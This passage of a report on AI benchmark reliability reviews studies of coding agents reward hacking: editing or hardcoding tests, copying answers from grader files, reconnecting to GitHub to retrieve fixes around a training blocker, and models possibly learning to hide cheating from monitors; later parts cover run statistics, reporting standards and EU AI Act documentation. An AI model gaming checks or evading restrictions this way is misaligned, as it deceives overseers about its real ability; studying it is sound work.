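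The model could solve most of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up, so the 63% figure overstates how much hacking raised its score. It first passed 87.1% of the tasks. Counting every retrieved fix as a failure would have lowered that to about 32%, but when Cursor removed the version history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again, the model still passed 73.0%. Even the 14-point drop may overstate the effect of hacking, because the restrictions also cut the agent off from ordinary documentation.

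### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Cursor had to trust a reviewing model's judgment. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by giving models tasks that have no honest solution. It takes problems from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and uses a language model to alter the tests so they contradict the instructions. In the "one-off" version, a single expected result changes, so a function that should return 4 has to return 5. In the "conflicting" version, an extra test requires the function to return both.

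For the SWE-bench tasks, they then run the altered tests on both the original fix and the unrepaired code, and discard any task where either one passes. This leaves 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 puzzles, each in both versions. The agent can read and edit the tests, but is told to follow the written description, leave the tests alone and report any flaw it finds. If it passes, it has almost certainly broken those instructions.

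GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned its expected output.

A model's cheating rate depends heavily on its prompt and tools. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% of the time with the strictest one. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting it stop and ask for human help cut the rate from 54% to 9%.

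*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) objects that in many of these "cheats" the model corrects a test that really is wrong, which a user might welcome even though the instructions forbid it. The design also cannot show how often a model cheats when an honest solution exists, so nobody can use its rates to correct an ordinary benchmark score. It is more useful for checking detectors, because the auditor knows which attempts cheated. When Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to pick out the cheats, the models caught 86–89% on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where the agents edited several files and sometimes offered plausible excuses, such as compatibility with older software.

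### Tasks with open loopholes

*EvilGenie* consists mostly of problems that a model can solve honestly, with obvious ways to cheat left open. It puts each of 154 hard puzzles from LiveCodeBench in a folder with a blank solution file, most of the test cases and the script that runs them. The agent can edit everything in the folder. *EvilGenie* uses three detectors: held-out test cases, a check for changes to the test files, and language models that judge the submitted code. A person then reviews whatever the detectors flag.

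On 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each hacked 0.7%, and Anthropic's Claude Code hacked 2.1%. The rates were higher on nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers, but the counts were small. Codex hacked in four attempts (44%), Gemini CLI in two (22%) and Claude Code in three (33%).

Claude Code's result also depends on the definition of reward hacking. In another 20.7% of the sound problems, it submitted a shortcut that worked for many inputs but not all, such as solving the small cases and always printing 0 for the large ones. Gabor and colleagues classify this as misaligned behavior but not as reward hacking, because it might be the model's best effort at a problem it could not solve. Including it would raise the rate from about 2% to 23%.

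The held-back tests were a poor detector of reward hacking. They flagged legitimate programs that had missed an unusual input, and some of Claude Code's shortcuts passed them. GPT-5, used as a judge, wrongly flagged one program on the sound problems and missed no hacks. But the auditors had only 12 confirmed hacks to test the judges on, all in short programs, so larger projects may be much harder to judge.

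*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests longer jobs, such as searching logs, cleaning data and speeding up programs. The environment logs every command and every file the agent opens, and fixed rules determine whether it took a shortcut. Correctness is scored separately, so an attempt can be both correct and a hack. In one task, the agent had to extract certain record numbers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 took two steps. It listed the folder, found an index file meant for the grading program and copied the numbers from it.

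Across 13 models, the reward-hacking rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On harder versions of the tasks with the same loopholes, the rate rose to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5, 1.2% for Opus 4.5 and 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Closing the loopholes cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and hardly affected how many tasks the models completed.

Thaman also checked the rules by hand. Three of 50 flagged attempts were false alarms, and none of 50 unflagged attempts was a hack. The second result is reassuring but weak evidence, because hacks could still make up about 6% of all unflagged attempts, which is more than the total hacking rate reported for eight of the 13 models.

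Rates vary even more when auditors plant the loopholes. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which hides shortcuts in machine learning tasks, 57.1% of the attempts by seven agents were hacks, and a prompt that stressed valid methods reduced this by only 6.2 percentage points. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants shortcuts that a program can recognize, so the count does not depend on a reviewer. Planted loopholes are good for comparing models under identical conditions. But the rate depends on how tempting and visible the shortcut is, so readers can infer little about other benchmarks from a figure like 57.1%.

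### Held-out tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, use hidden tests as the measure itself. The benchmark has 30 large programming projects, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which covers one feature. The hidden tests combine those features. For a database, the visible tests check joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a hidden test might use all three in one query. The result is

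gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

The hidden tests add no new requirements, so a program that fully meets the specification has no gap between its visible and hidden test scores. Every agent scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 points, depending on how it searched for solutions. Among the worst tenth of results, the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in project size, with a lot of scatter. Asked to write a compiler, one agent stored the answers to the visible tests in a 2,900-line table.

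Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which goes too far. The compiler was a blatant hack, but an agent can build each feature in good faith and fail to make them work together. Under the process test in *The Verification Horizon*, that failure is an honest error. Whatever its cause, the gap is a good measure of how much the visible tests overstate the program's quality. Someone would have to read the attempts to find out how much of it comes from cheating.

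### Reading the transcripts

METR reads transcripts of models attempting its ordinary test tasks. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallowed. This method works on any benchmark with saved transcripts and gives a cheating rate for the same attempts used to calculate a published score.

The number of transcripts makes these audits difficult. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it found 18 hacks in 789 attempts, or 2.3%. Gabor and colleagues report that METR's automatic judge wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest attempts and missed 16.7% of hacks. If those rates held for all 789 attempts, the judge would have flagged about 15 real hacks and 35 honest attempts. People have to check the flags because, when cheating is rare, most flags are false even with a fairly accurate judge.

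Reviewers can also count attempts to cheat that could not succeed. Gui took 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, including Linux, and gave each model three tries per task. The agents could read the code but not change it, they had no internet access, and Gui had removed every trace of the later fixes. The review rates attempts to get the answer by how far the agent strayed from normal engineering. Looking for later versions of the project is low severity, trying to recover deleted versions from the project's internal storage is high, and searching the rest of the computer or probing the limits of the test environment is critical. Nearly every model tried at least one of these, mostly on the harder tasks.

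Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. Its only flagged behavior was a query about installed software, which made sense for the task. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. But Cursor audited the same model and judged that it had looked up most of its successful fixes, which is strong evidence against Gui's conclusion. Cursor's standard setup gave the model a working internet connection and answers to find, while Gui's gave it neither. Good behavior in a sealed environment evidently does not predict how a model will behave with internet access.

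### Tracking during training

All these audits examine a finished model. A developer can also look for hacking in the rollouts during reinforcement learning, before the updates reinforce it. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Qwen team did this for a coding model. Before training, the team removed the links and later versions through which an agent could find the real fix. Later in training, as the model became more capable, it began to get around this by reconnecting the project to GitHub, where the original code was stored, or by downloading the history with other tools.

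The team could not cut off internet access, because agents need it to install software and read documentation. Instead, it added a rule that blocks any command containing both a link to a code repository and a network tool, and tells the agent why. It then compared training runs with and without the blocker and inspected rollouts by hand. The team concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated hacking, but it based this on its own inspection rather than a measured rate. A keyword rule also catches only the routes the team anticipated.

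A sudden jump in a benchmark score can also be a sign of reward hacking. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run whose SWE-bench Pro score rose by about 20% over a weekend, to around 64%, with no similar rise on other benchmarks. The company suspected a hack and soon found one. Gradual hacking would not stand out in this way. Rogero recounts that OpenAI models exploited an internal software system for over two months during training, and that the company noticed only when the system crashed in July 2026.

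Audits of rollouts show what a model did but not why. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) try to measure whether a model acts on what it thinks the grader wants in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and the company's leadership prefers another; in the other set, the preferences are reversed. If each copy then writes in the style its grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader. This tendency grew across several stages of one o3 training run that did not include safety training. It is not the same as reward hacking, because a model can cheat out of habit without considering the grader, and a model that wants to please the grader may behave well whenever it expects a check.

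### Whether more capable models cheat more

The audits disagree on whether stronger models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Jain found a steep rise within the Claude family. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, sealing the environment lowered Opus 4.6's score by 0.3 points, Opus 4.7's by 4.3 and Opus 4.8's by 9.1, all at their highest settings. GPT-5.4's and GPT-5.5's scores changed by between 3 and 4 points, with no rise. Zhao and colleagues instead found smaller gaps for stronger models. Gabor and colleagues saw no clear trend over time, except a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models.

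Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in study design. On a fixed set of solvable problems, a stronger model has less need to cheat, and Gabor and colleagues warn that the hacking may have moved to harder tasks. The *SpecBench* gap also includes honest failures, which are more common in weaker models. Impossible tasks have no honest solution, so they favor whichever model is best at getting around the tests. This design difference could also explain why Zhong and colleagues saw more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks, whereas Thaman and Gui saw more on hard tasks. When no task has an honest solution, difficulty mainly affects how much work it takes to cheat.

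Training seems to affect reward hacking more than general ability does. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed nearly the same share of tasks (88.5% and 87.9%), but their hacking rates were 0% and 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but V3, which had mostly fine-tuning afterward, hacked 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning, in settings that included sales and customer service as well as coding. The hacking rate rose in all four pairs, by between 32% (for Olmo 3) and 170%. The increase was much larger in the coding settings, which resemble the tasks developers use for this kind of training. None of these comparisons completely isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, since the models in a pair can differ in other ways, but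 they point in the same direction.

### Correcting a score: an example

Suppose a model makes 200 attempts and 120 pass, for a score of 60%. A reviewer reads the 120 passes and flags 30 as hacks. Earlier checks showed that this reviewer catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest passes. If h is the true number of hacked passes, then

0.8h + 0.1(120 − h) = 30,

so h = 18 / 0.7, or about 26.

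| | Hacked passes | Honest passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20.6 | 9.4 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 5.1 | 84.9 | 90 |
| Total | 25.7 | 94.3 | 120 |

About 94 passes were legitimate, so the corrected score is 94.3 / 200, or 47%. Subtracting all 30 flagged passes would have given 45%, which is too low because the reviewer's false flags outnumbered the hacks it missed.

The result depends heavily on the reviewer's accuracy. If the reviewer caught only 50% of hacks, within the range Zhong and colleagues found for complex tasks, the same 30 flags would imply 45 hacks and a score of 37.5%. If it caught 80% of hacks but wrongly flagged 25% of honest passes, false alarms alone would explain all 30 flags, and the score would remain 60%. The number of flags alone is therefore compatible with anything from a serious problem to none, so an audit report has to state both error rates and the number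 of hand-checked cases used to estimate them.

The report also has to give the denominator for each rate. The 26 hacks are 21% of the passes but 13% of the attempts, and a reader could easily compare one model's share of passes with another's share of attempts. Cursor's 63% is a share of successes, whereas its figures for web and history lookups are shares of all attempts. Gabor and colleagues could not tell which denominator Anthropic had used for a rate in one of its system cards. If the reviewer reads only the passes, the report should disclose that, because a model can also cheat and fail. In *EvilGenie*, Claude Code sometimes hardcoded the answers to a few test cases and still failed the others.

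Finally, the report has to explain how it scored the hacked passes. Counting them as failures gives 47%. Discarding them leaves 94.3 passes in 174.3 attempts, or 54%. Rerunning those tasks without the loophole, as Anthropic did for its team of agents, gives a result between 47% and 60%; if the model solved half of them honestly, the result would also be about 54%. Counting hacks as failures penalizes the model for cheating on tasks it could have solved, while discarding them assumes it would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. A new run in a sealed environment is the best guide to ability, but it costs more and doesn't show how the model behaves when it can cheat.

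### When cheating makes a result unusable

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its time horizon, here the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

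| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why that interval is so wide. METR also considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons anywhere near 270 hours. It concluded that none of the figures robustly measured the model's capabilities. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

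METR ranks the model's cheating rate in its summary but does not give the figure. It notes that the rate may also depend on METR's prompts and task wording. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Penalizing visible cheating during training can make the cheating harder to see, as Rogero notes, so a low rate would not necessarily have been better news. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed far less misbehavior, METR would want to know whether it had stopped cheating or had learned to avoid detection. METR says that finding out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a normal pre-release test does not provide.

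## What must be published for an evaluation to be reproduced

METR could calculate three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because it had a record of every attempt. A reader with only a headline score cannot do this. People use "reproduce" for three checks, each of which needs different material: recomputing a score from the recorded answers, running the test again on the same model, and training the model again.

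| Check | What the developer has to release | Who can do it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the score | The model's answer to each item, the correct answers, the grading program and the rule for combining attempts | Anyone with a computer | Grading mistakes, faulty questions, the effect of leaving out leaked items or hacked passes |
| Rerun the test | The items and grading program, exact model version, prompts, tools, sampling settings, token budget and number of runs | Anyone who can use that version of the model and pay for the computation | A lucky run, or a score that depends on unusual settings |
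| Retrain the model | The training data, code, settings and any starting weights | Organizations with enough processors | Whether the method produces the reported ability |

A reader can recompute a score without access to the model. In the earlier example of a 500-item test with 50 leaked items, a reader with the model's answers and a list of the leaked items could work out the clean score of 60%. To look for reward hacking, the reader would also need the agent's full transcripts, since a copied bug fix looks the same as one the agent wrote itself. But recomputing cannot show that the released model produced the answers, or that the developer did not run the test five times and publish the best run.

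A rerun can show whether the score was typical, if the same version of the model is still available. It does not detect contamination, because a model that has memorized the answers will do just as well the second time.

Few outsiders could afford to retrain a frontier model, but releasing the data and code still lets them search for test items and estimate the compute, as they can with Olmo 3. Even with everything released, a second training run produces a somewhat different model. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026), which presents a training method, repeated its experiments on a small model with five random seeds, which set the order of the data and other chance choices. Scores on two short mathematics tests varied between seeds by about as much as the method had improved them.

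### Why the number of runs matters

AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each one is worth 100/30, or about 3.3 points. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each question. The standard deviation of its score on a single run is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 30) = 0.089, or 8.9 points.

The standard deviation of a single run's score, 8.9 points, is almost three questions. If two equally good models each take the test once, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 12.6 points, so a 10-point lead could easily arise by chance. Averaging several runs divides the standard deviation of a model's score by the square root of the number of runs. Ten runs reduce it from 8.9 points to 2.8, and the 64 runs that DeepSeek used reduce it to 1.1. Real scores vary somewhat less than this because a model solves some questions every time and others never.

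Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured this variation by testing nine small open models 20 times each. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is too high for a 30-question test, where independent attempts give at most about 9, and it may describe the gap between the best and worst runs. Their ten-run averages are more useful. Three of the models they tested are a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and two that other teams made from it with further reinforcement learning:

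| Model | AIME 2024, mean and standard deviation | AIME 2025, mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

On AIME 2024, Open-RS2 is 2.6 points ahead of the original model. The standard error of that difference is √((4.8² + 7.7²) / 10), or 2.9 points, so the lead could easily be noise. DeepScaleR leads by 8.3 points, over three times the standard error, and by a similar margin on AIME 2025. The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

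Other work supports the advice. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) tested one model on AIME 2024 in 16 batches of eight runs, and the batch averages still had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that accuracy from a single pass over AIME 2025 is questionable, and gives this as one reason outside tests disagree with model cards.

Scores depend on settings as well as chance. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. One model's AIME 2024 score differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters with different hardware, even after averaging over several runs. If a developer publishes only "AIME 2024: 37%", an outsider who gets 31% cannot tell whether the difference comes from luck, settings or a mistake.

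More runs do not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. If a model always solves the same 18 questions and never the other 12, it scores 60% every time, but on another exam of equal difficulty it might well solve 15 or 21. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports that its scores varied by less than half a point between seeds and that the choice of questions is the larger source of uncertainty.

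ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better. Publishing each model's answer to every question allows a sharper comparison, because readers can count the questions that only one of the two models solved. If the rival solved the same 83 questions and four more, two equally good models would produce a split this one-sided one time in eight. If the rival solved 17 questions that the first model missed, and missed 13 that the first model solved, equally good models would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time.

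### STREAM

Several groups have tried to standardize what developers report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat a test addresses, how its designers built and graded it, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, how people or other models performed, and what the developer concluded.

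For each criterion, a report gets one point, half a point or nothing. Half a point requires all the minimum details, and a full point also requires all or most of the further ones. The details have to be in the model report itself, so a link to the benchmark's original paper earns nothing. These requirements matter most for anyone who wants to rerun a test or interpret the result:

| Subject | Minimum | Added for full compliance |
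|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which tested version, if any, is identical to the released one | An estimate of the difference in capability, if none is identical |
| Prompts and tools | How the testers prompted the model, and whether it had tools | How they designed the prompts, with examples, and a list of the tools |
| Sampling and limits | The sampling strategy, such as taking the best of five answers | Temperature, and the limits on tokens or time |
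| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| Contamination | Nothing | Whether the developer tested for it, with a summary of any results |

A report can therefore earn half a point on each criterion without giving the token limit or the number of runs. The requirement on contamination is weak even at the higher level. It appears in the detailed checklist for a criterion about alternative testing conditions, but not in that criterion's main description. A developer can comply by stating that it did not test for contamination. If it did test, it does not have to report the method, the overlap rate or the score on clean items.

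STREAM has no criterion on training compute or reward hacking. Leaving out reward hacking hardly matters for multiple-choice questions about biology. But the standard also applies to tests of agents, and McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity, where agents have more opportunities to cheat.

STREAM covers only the reporting, so full marks do not mean that a test was good. Developers may leave out hazardous details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Outsiders can grade published reports against STREAM's criteria, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) does for several releases.

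### Evaluation Cards

STREAM depends on developers to write fuller reports. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that gathers results evaluators have already published and marks what is missing. The system includes 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Its framework, based on a review of 52 papers, covers five stages of an evaluation: design, preparation, execution, later use and publication.

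For each result, the system shows four signals but assigns no grades or pass marks. Reproducibility shows whether the evaluator reported the temperature and the maximum number of output tokens and, for agents, the testing software, the evaluation plan and the limits. Completeness is the share of 28 documentation fields filled in for the benchmark. Provenance shows whether the developer or someone else reported the score. Comparability flags scores that differ by more than 5% between sources or setups.

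Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one reproducibility field. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a result, developers had filled in none of the basic fields and outsiders had filled in 16.6%. These figures probably overstate how much developers withhold, because they cover only information that reached the database. For instance, DeepSeek stated its token limit in its paper, where automated collection might miss it.

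The reproducibility signal also requires too little information. It omits random seeds and hardware, so a result can pass and still be hard to repeat. The 5% threshold doesn't account for chance variation, even though a difference of two questions on AIME changes a score by 6.7 points. In half of the 181 groups of scores from several organizations, the scores differed by more than the threshold, but without run counts nobody can tell how many of those disagreements are real.

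The framework's preparation stage has a heading for "contamination, gaming & awareness", but none of the four signals measures contamination or reward hacking. The framework has no heading for training compute.

### Releasing every answer

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for evaluators to publish the content of each item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. Evaluators already have this material when they calculate an average, so they would not need to run the model again. The paper's archive, OpenEval, holds over 10.7 million responses from 444 models in a common format. It stores the original question separately from the exact input the model received, so readers can check whether two evaluators used different prompts for the same benchmark.

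One of the paper's analyses covers 1,000 simple deduction puzzles about which animal fears which. The puzzles fell into three clusters according to which models solved them, and the clusters largely matched the correct answer. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" were in one cluster, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" were in another. Some of the difference between models therefore came from a preference for naming certain animals rather than from skill at deduction, and this can't be seen from the average score.

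As the paper acknowledges, suspicious patterns in item-level answers are a reason to investigate whether a test leaked, but they don't prove that it did. How useful released responses are for detecting reward hacking depends largely on whether they include the agent's transcript. OpenEval's format can hold transcripts, but the paper's list of what to release does not specifically include them.

| Proposal | Test-time compute | Training compute | Contamination | Reward hacking |
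|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Token or time limits, for full compliance | Nothing | Whether the developer checked, for full compliance | Nothing |
| Evaluation Cards | Output limit, and further limits for agents | Nothing | A heading in the framework, but no signal | "Gaming", under the same heading, but no signal |
| Item-level release | The conditions of each test | Nothing | Answers from which others can calculate clean scores | Responses, with no explicit demand for transcripts |

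### Publishing a test without spoiling it

One objection to item-level release is that published questions end up in training data. The item-level paper argues that secrecy also makes contamination harder to prevent, because developers cannot filter out items they do not know about. It suggests withholding some items, giving others only to registered researchers, or publishing them after a fixed delay. It says that nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards work.

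ISED is more cautious and advises evaluators to withhold a large proportion of a test as a control, because developers can use published items to generate similar training problems. This control is imperfect, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on half of a benchmark can raise scores on the other half. ISED also recommends varying the amount of detail by audience and giving sensitive material only to governments and other trusted bodies.

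Canary strings are the easiest protection to add to items that do become public. They help developers filter their data. According to *BetterBench* (2024), which assesses the quality of benchmarks, a benchmark's designers can also look for signs of the string in a finished model to find out who trained on their benchmark. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, puts a canary string in every item.

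*BetterBench* also suggests encrypting the test files and publishing the key. This keeps web scrapers from reading the files, but it does not stop a person who wants to cheat. Ordinary compression is not enough because some scrapers unpack compressed files.

Designers can also publish the questions and hide the answers. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that researchers then depend on a central evaluator and find it harder to analyze errors. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a proposal called hashmarks that avoids the central evaluator. A hash function turns a text into a short fingerprint that nobody can convert back. Designers publish the fingerprint of each answer, and anyone can hash a model's answer and see whether it matches. This suits long answers better than short ones. AIME answers are whole numbers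 from 0 to 999, so with a plain hash a computer could try all of them in an instant.

Hashes are also useful for tests that stay private. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, points out that a benchmark's owner could show an auditor good questions and then test models on bad ones. To rule this out, the owner publishes a cryptographic commitment beforehand, such as a hash of the whole test, which will no longer match if any question changes. *MedPhysBench* has published a commitment to its 1,200 hidden items, along with hashes that fix their wording and the grading program. A program generates the items from a secret key, so if they leak, the designers can produce a new set with a new key. A commitment proves that the test has not changed, but not that the questions are sound or that nobody has seen them.

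Outsiders can check a commitment themselves only after the owner reveals the test. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a competition in which developers submit their models before anyone sees the tasks. The organizers run every model with the same software and must release the material afterward. If a test must stay secret, the owner can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes how a developer could use one to prove its model's score on a private test while sharing only the test's hash.

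Evaluators who test a closed model usually send their questions to its owner. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot that kept the questions from the owner and the model from the evaluators. The pilot used a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the cloud company cannot read it. The chip signs a hash of the software it is running, and both sides check this before they upload anything. Each side must also approve the other's code. Either may hide parts of its own code, but those parts can call only approved functions that cannot send data out. In the pilot, evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, and from Singapore's AI safety institute.

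The protection fails if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the chip manufacturers. Many of the paper's authors also work at Google. The enclave released only aggregate scores, which outsiders cannot recompute or search for cheating. Since both sides approve the code, they could agree to also release whether the model answered each hidden item correctly, which would allow paired comparisons between models without revealing the questions.

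## What laws and government agreements require

A developer can refuse to use a secure enclave or to release its answers item by item, but governments can compel disclosure. Several now do, though their rules deal mostly with compute and the origin of training data. None of the main laws and agreements requires a developer to report a train-test overlap rate or a reward-hacking rate, or to publish a model's training compute. Some regulators can demand the compute figure in confidence.

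### The articles of the AI Act

Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets documentation duties for every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires providers to give the AI Office and national authorities, on request, technical documentation covering the training and testing process and the evaluation results. Providers must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, subject to the protection of trade secrets. They must publish a summary of the content used for training.

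Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The provider must report the computing resources used for training (such as the number of floating-point operations), the training time and the energy consumed. It must also describe its training, testing and validation data, including where the data came from and how it filtered them. For models with systemic risk, the provider must also describe its evaluation strategy, including the criteria and metrics, and any red-teaming and fine-tuning.

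Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. It does not require them to publish the results. Under Article 52, they must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a listing shows only that a model crossed the threshold or that the Commission designated it for another reason.

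Contamination and reward hacking appear in neither article nor in the annex. The Commission could add them to the annex without new legislation, because Article 53 lets it amend the annexes as the technology develops. The same article allows it to adopt a binding method for measuring compute, so that figures from different companies can be compared and verified.

### Who receives the compute figure

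Providers can show that they comply through the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Providers that do not sign it must use other adequate means to show that they comply. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and calls Meta the most prominent company outside the Code.

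The Code's transparency chapter comes with a template, the *Model Documentation Form*, which specifies how much detail each recipient gets:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| How the provider measured it | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | A range | A range |
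| Amount of training, testing and validation data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Calendar days and processor-days | A range | Nothing |
| Compute for a sample task after training | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures | Nothing |
| How the provider processed the data | General description | General description | General description |

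Providers give the information in the last column to their business customers without waiting for a request. The AI Office has to request the information it wants, state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and ask only for what is strictly necessary for its task. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. The AI Office and national authorities must keep the information confidential.

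The AI Office would receive enough information to check a compute figure. For the model in the earlier worked example, the Office would see a total of 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 10¹¹ parameters and 1.5 × 10¹³ pretraining tokens. From the parameters and tokens it could calculate 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, then look for the remaining tenth in the description of the method. It could also calculate pretraining compute from the hardware. The run took 2.1 × 10⁵ processor-days, which the developer may round to 2 × 10⁵ on the form. At 50% utilization, the rounded figure gives 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the first result. The form has no separate field for utilization, so the Office would have to find that number in the description too.

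A national authority could not do this. It would see a total of 10²⁵, a token count of 2 × 10¹³ and a range for the number of parameters. If that range were 100 billion to 500 billion, it would estimate pretraining alone at between 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁵, which is above the true total even at the low end.

The form has no field for contamination, reward hacking or benchmark scores. The nearest entry is the description of data processing, which has a recommended length of 300 words. A developer could use it to explain how it removed test questions, but the form's examples are of ordinary cleaning, such as filtering out advertisements.

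Companies that build on a model can also request additional information if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for their own system, according to the chapter's text in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). The provider normally has 14 days to supply it. A company choosing a coding model could reasonably argue that it needs the score on uncontaminated items, though the provider could reply that this is a trade secret. The chapter only encourages signatories to consider releasing some of the documentation to the public.

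### Test data and transcripts in the safety chapter

The other relevant chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. It comes closer to addressing contamination than the Act does, because it defines a three-part quality standard for evaluations: internal validity (the result is accurate for the test setting), external validity (the result predicts behavior elsewhere) and reproducibility.

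The glossary gives examples of how a developer can demonstrate internal validity. One is keeping test data out of training, for instance by using canary strings. Others are running an evaluation several times under different conditions and inspecting the model's transcripts in detail, which is how auditors find reward hacking. Because these are only examples, a developer could show internal validity in other ways and does not have to report an overlap rate.

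The chapter treats reproducibility similarly. A developer can demonstrate it by having outsiders successfully replicate the results, by using public tools, or by securely giving the AI Office the test data, code and details of the computing environment. The last option would let the regulator rerun tests that are not public.

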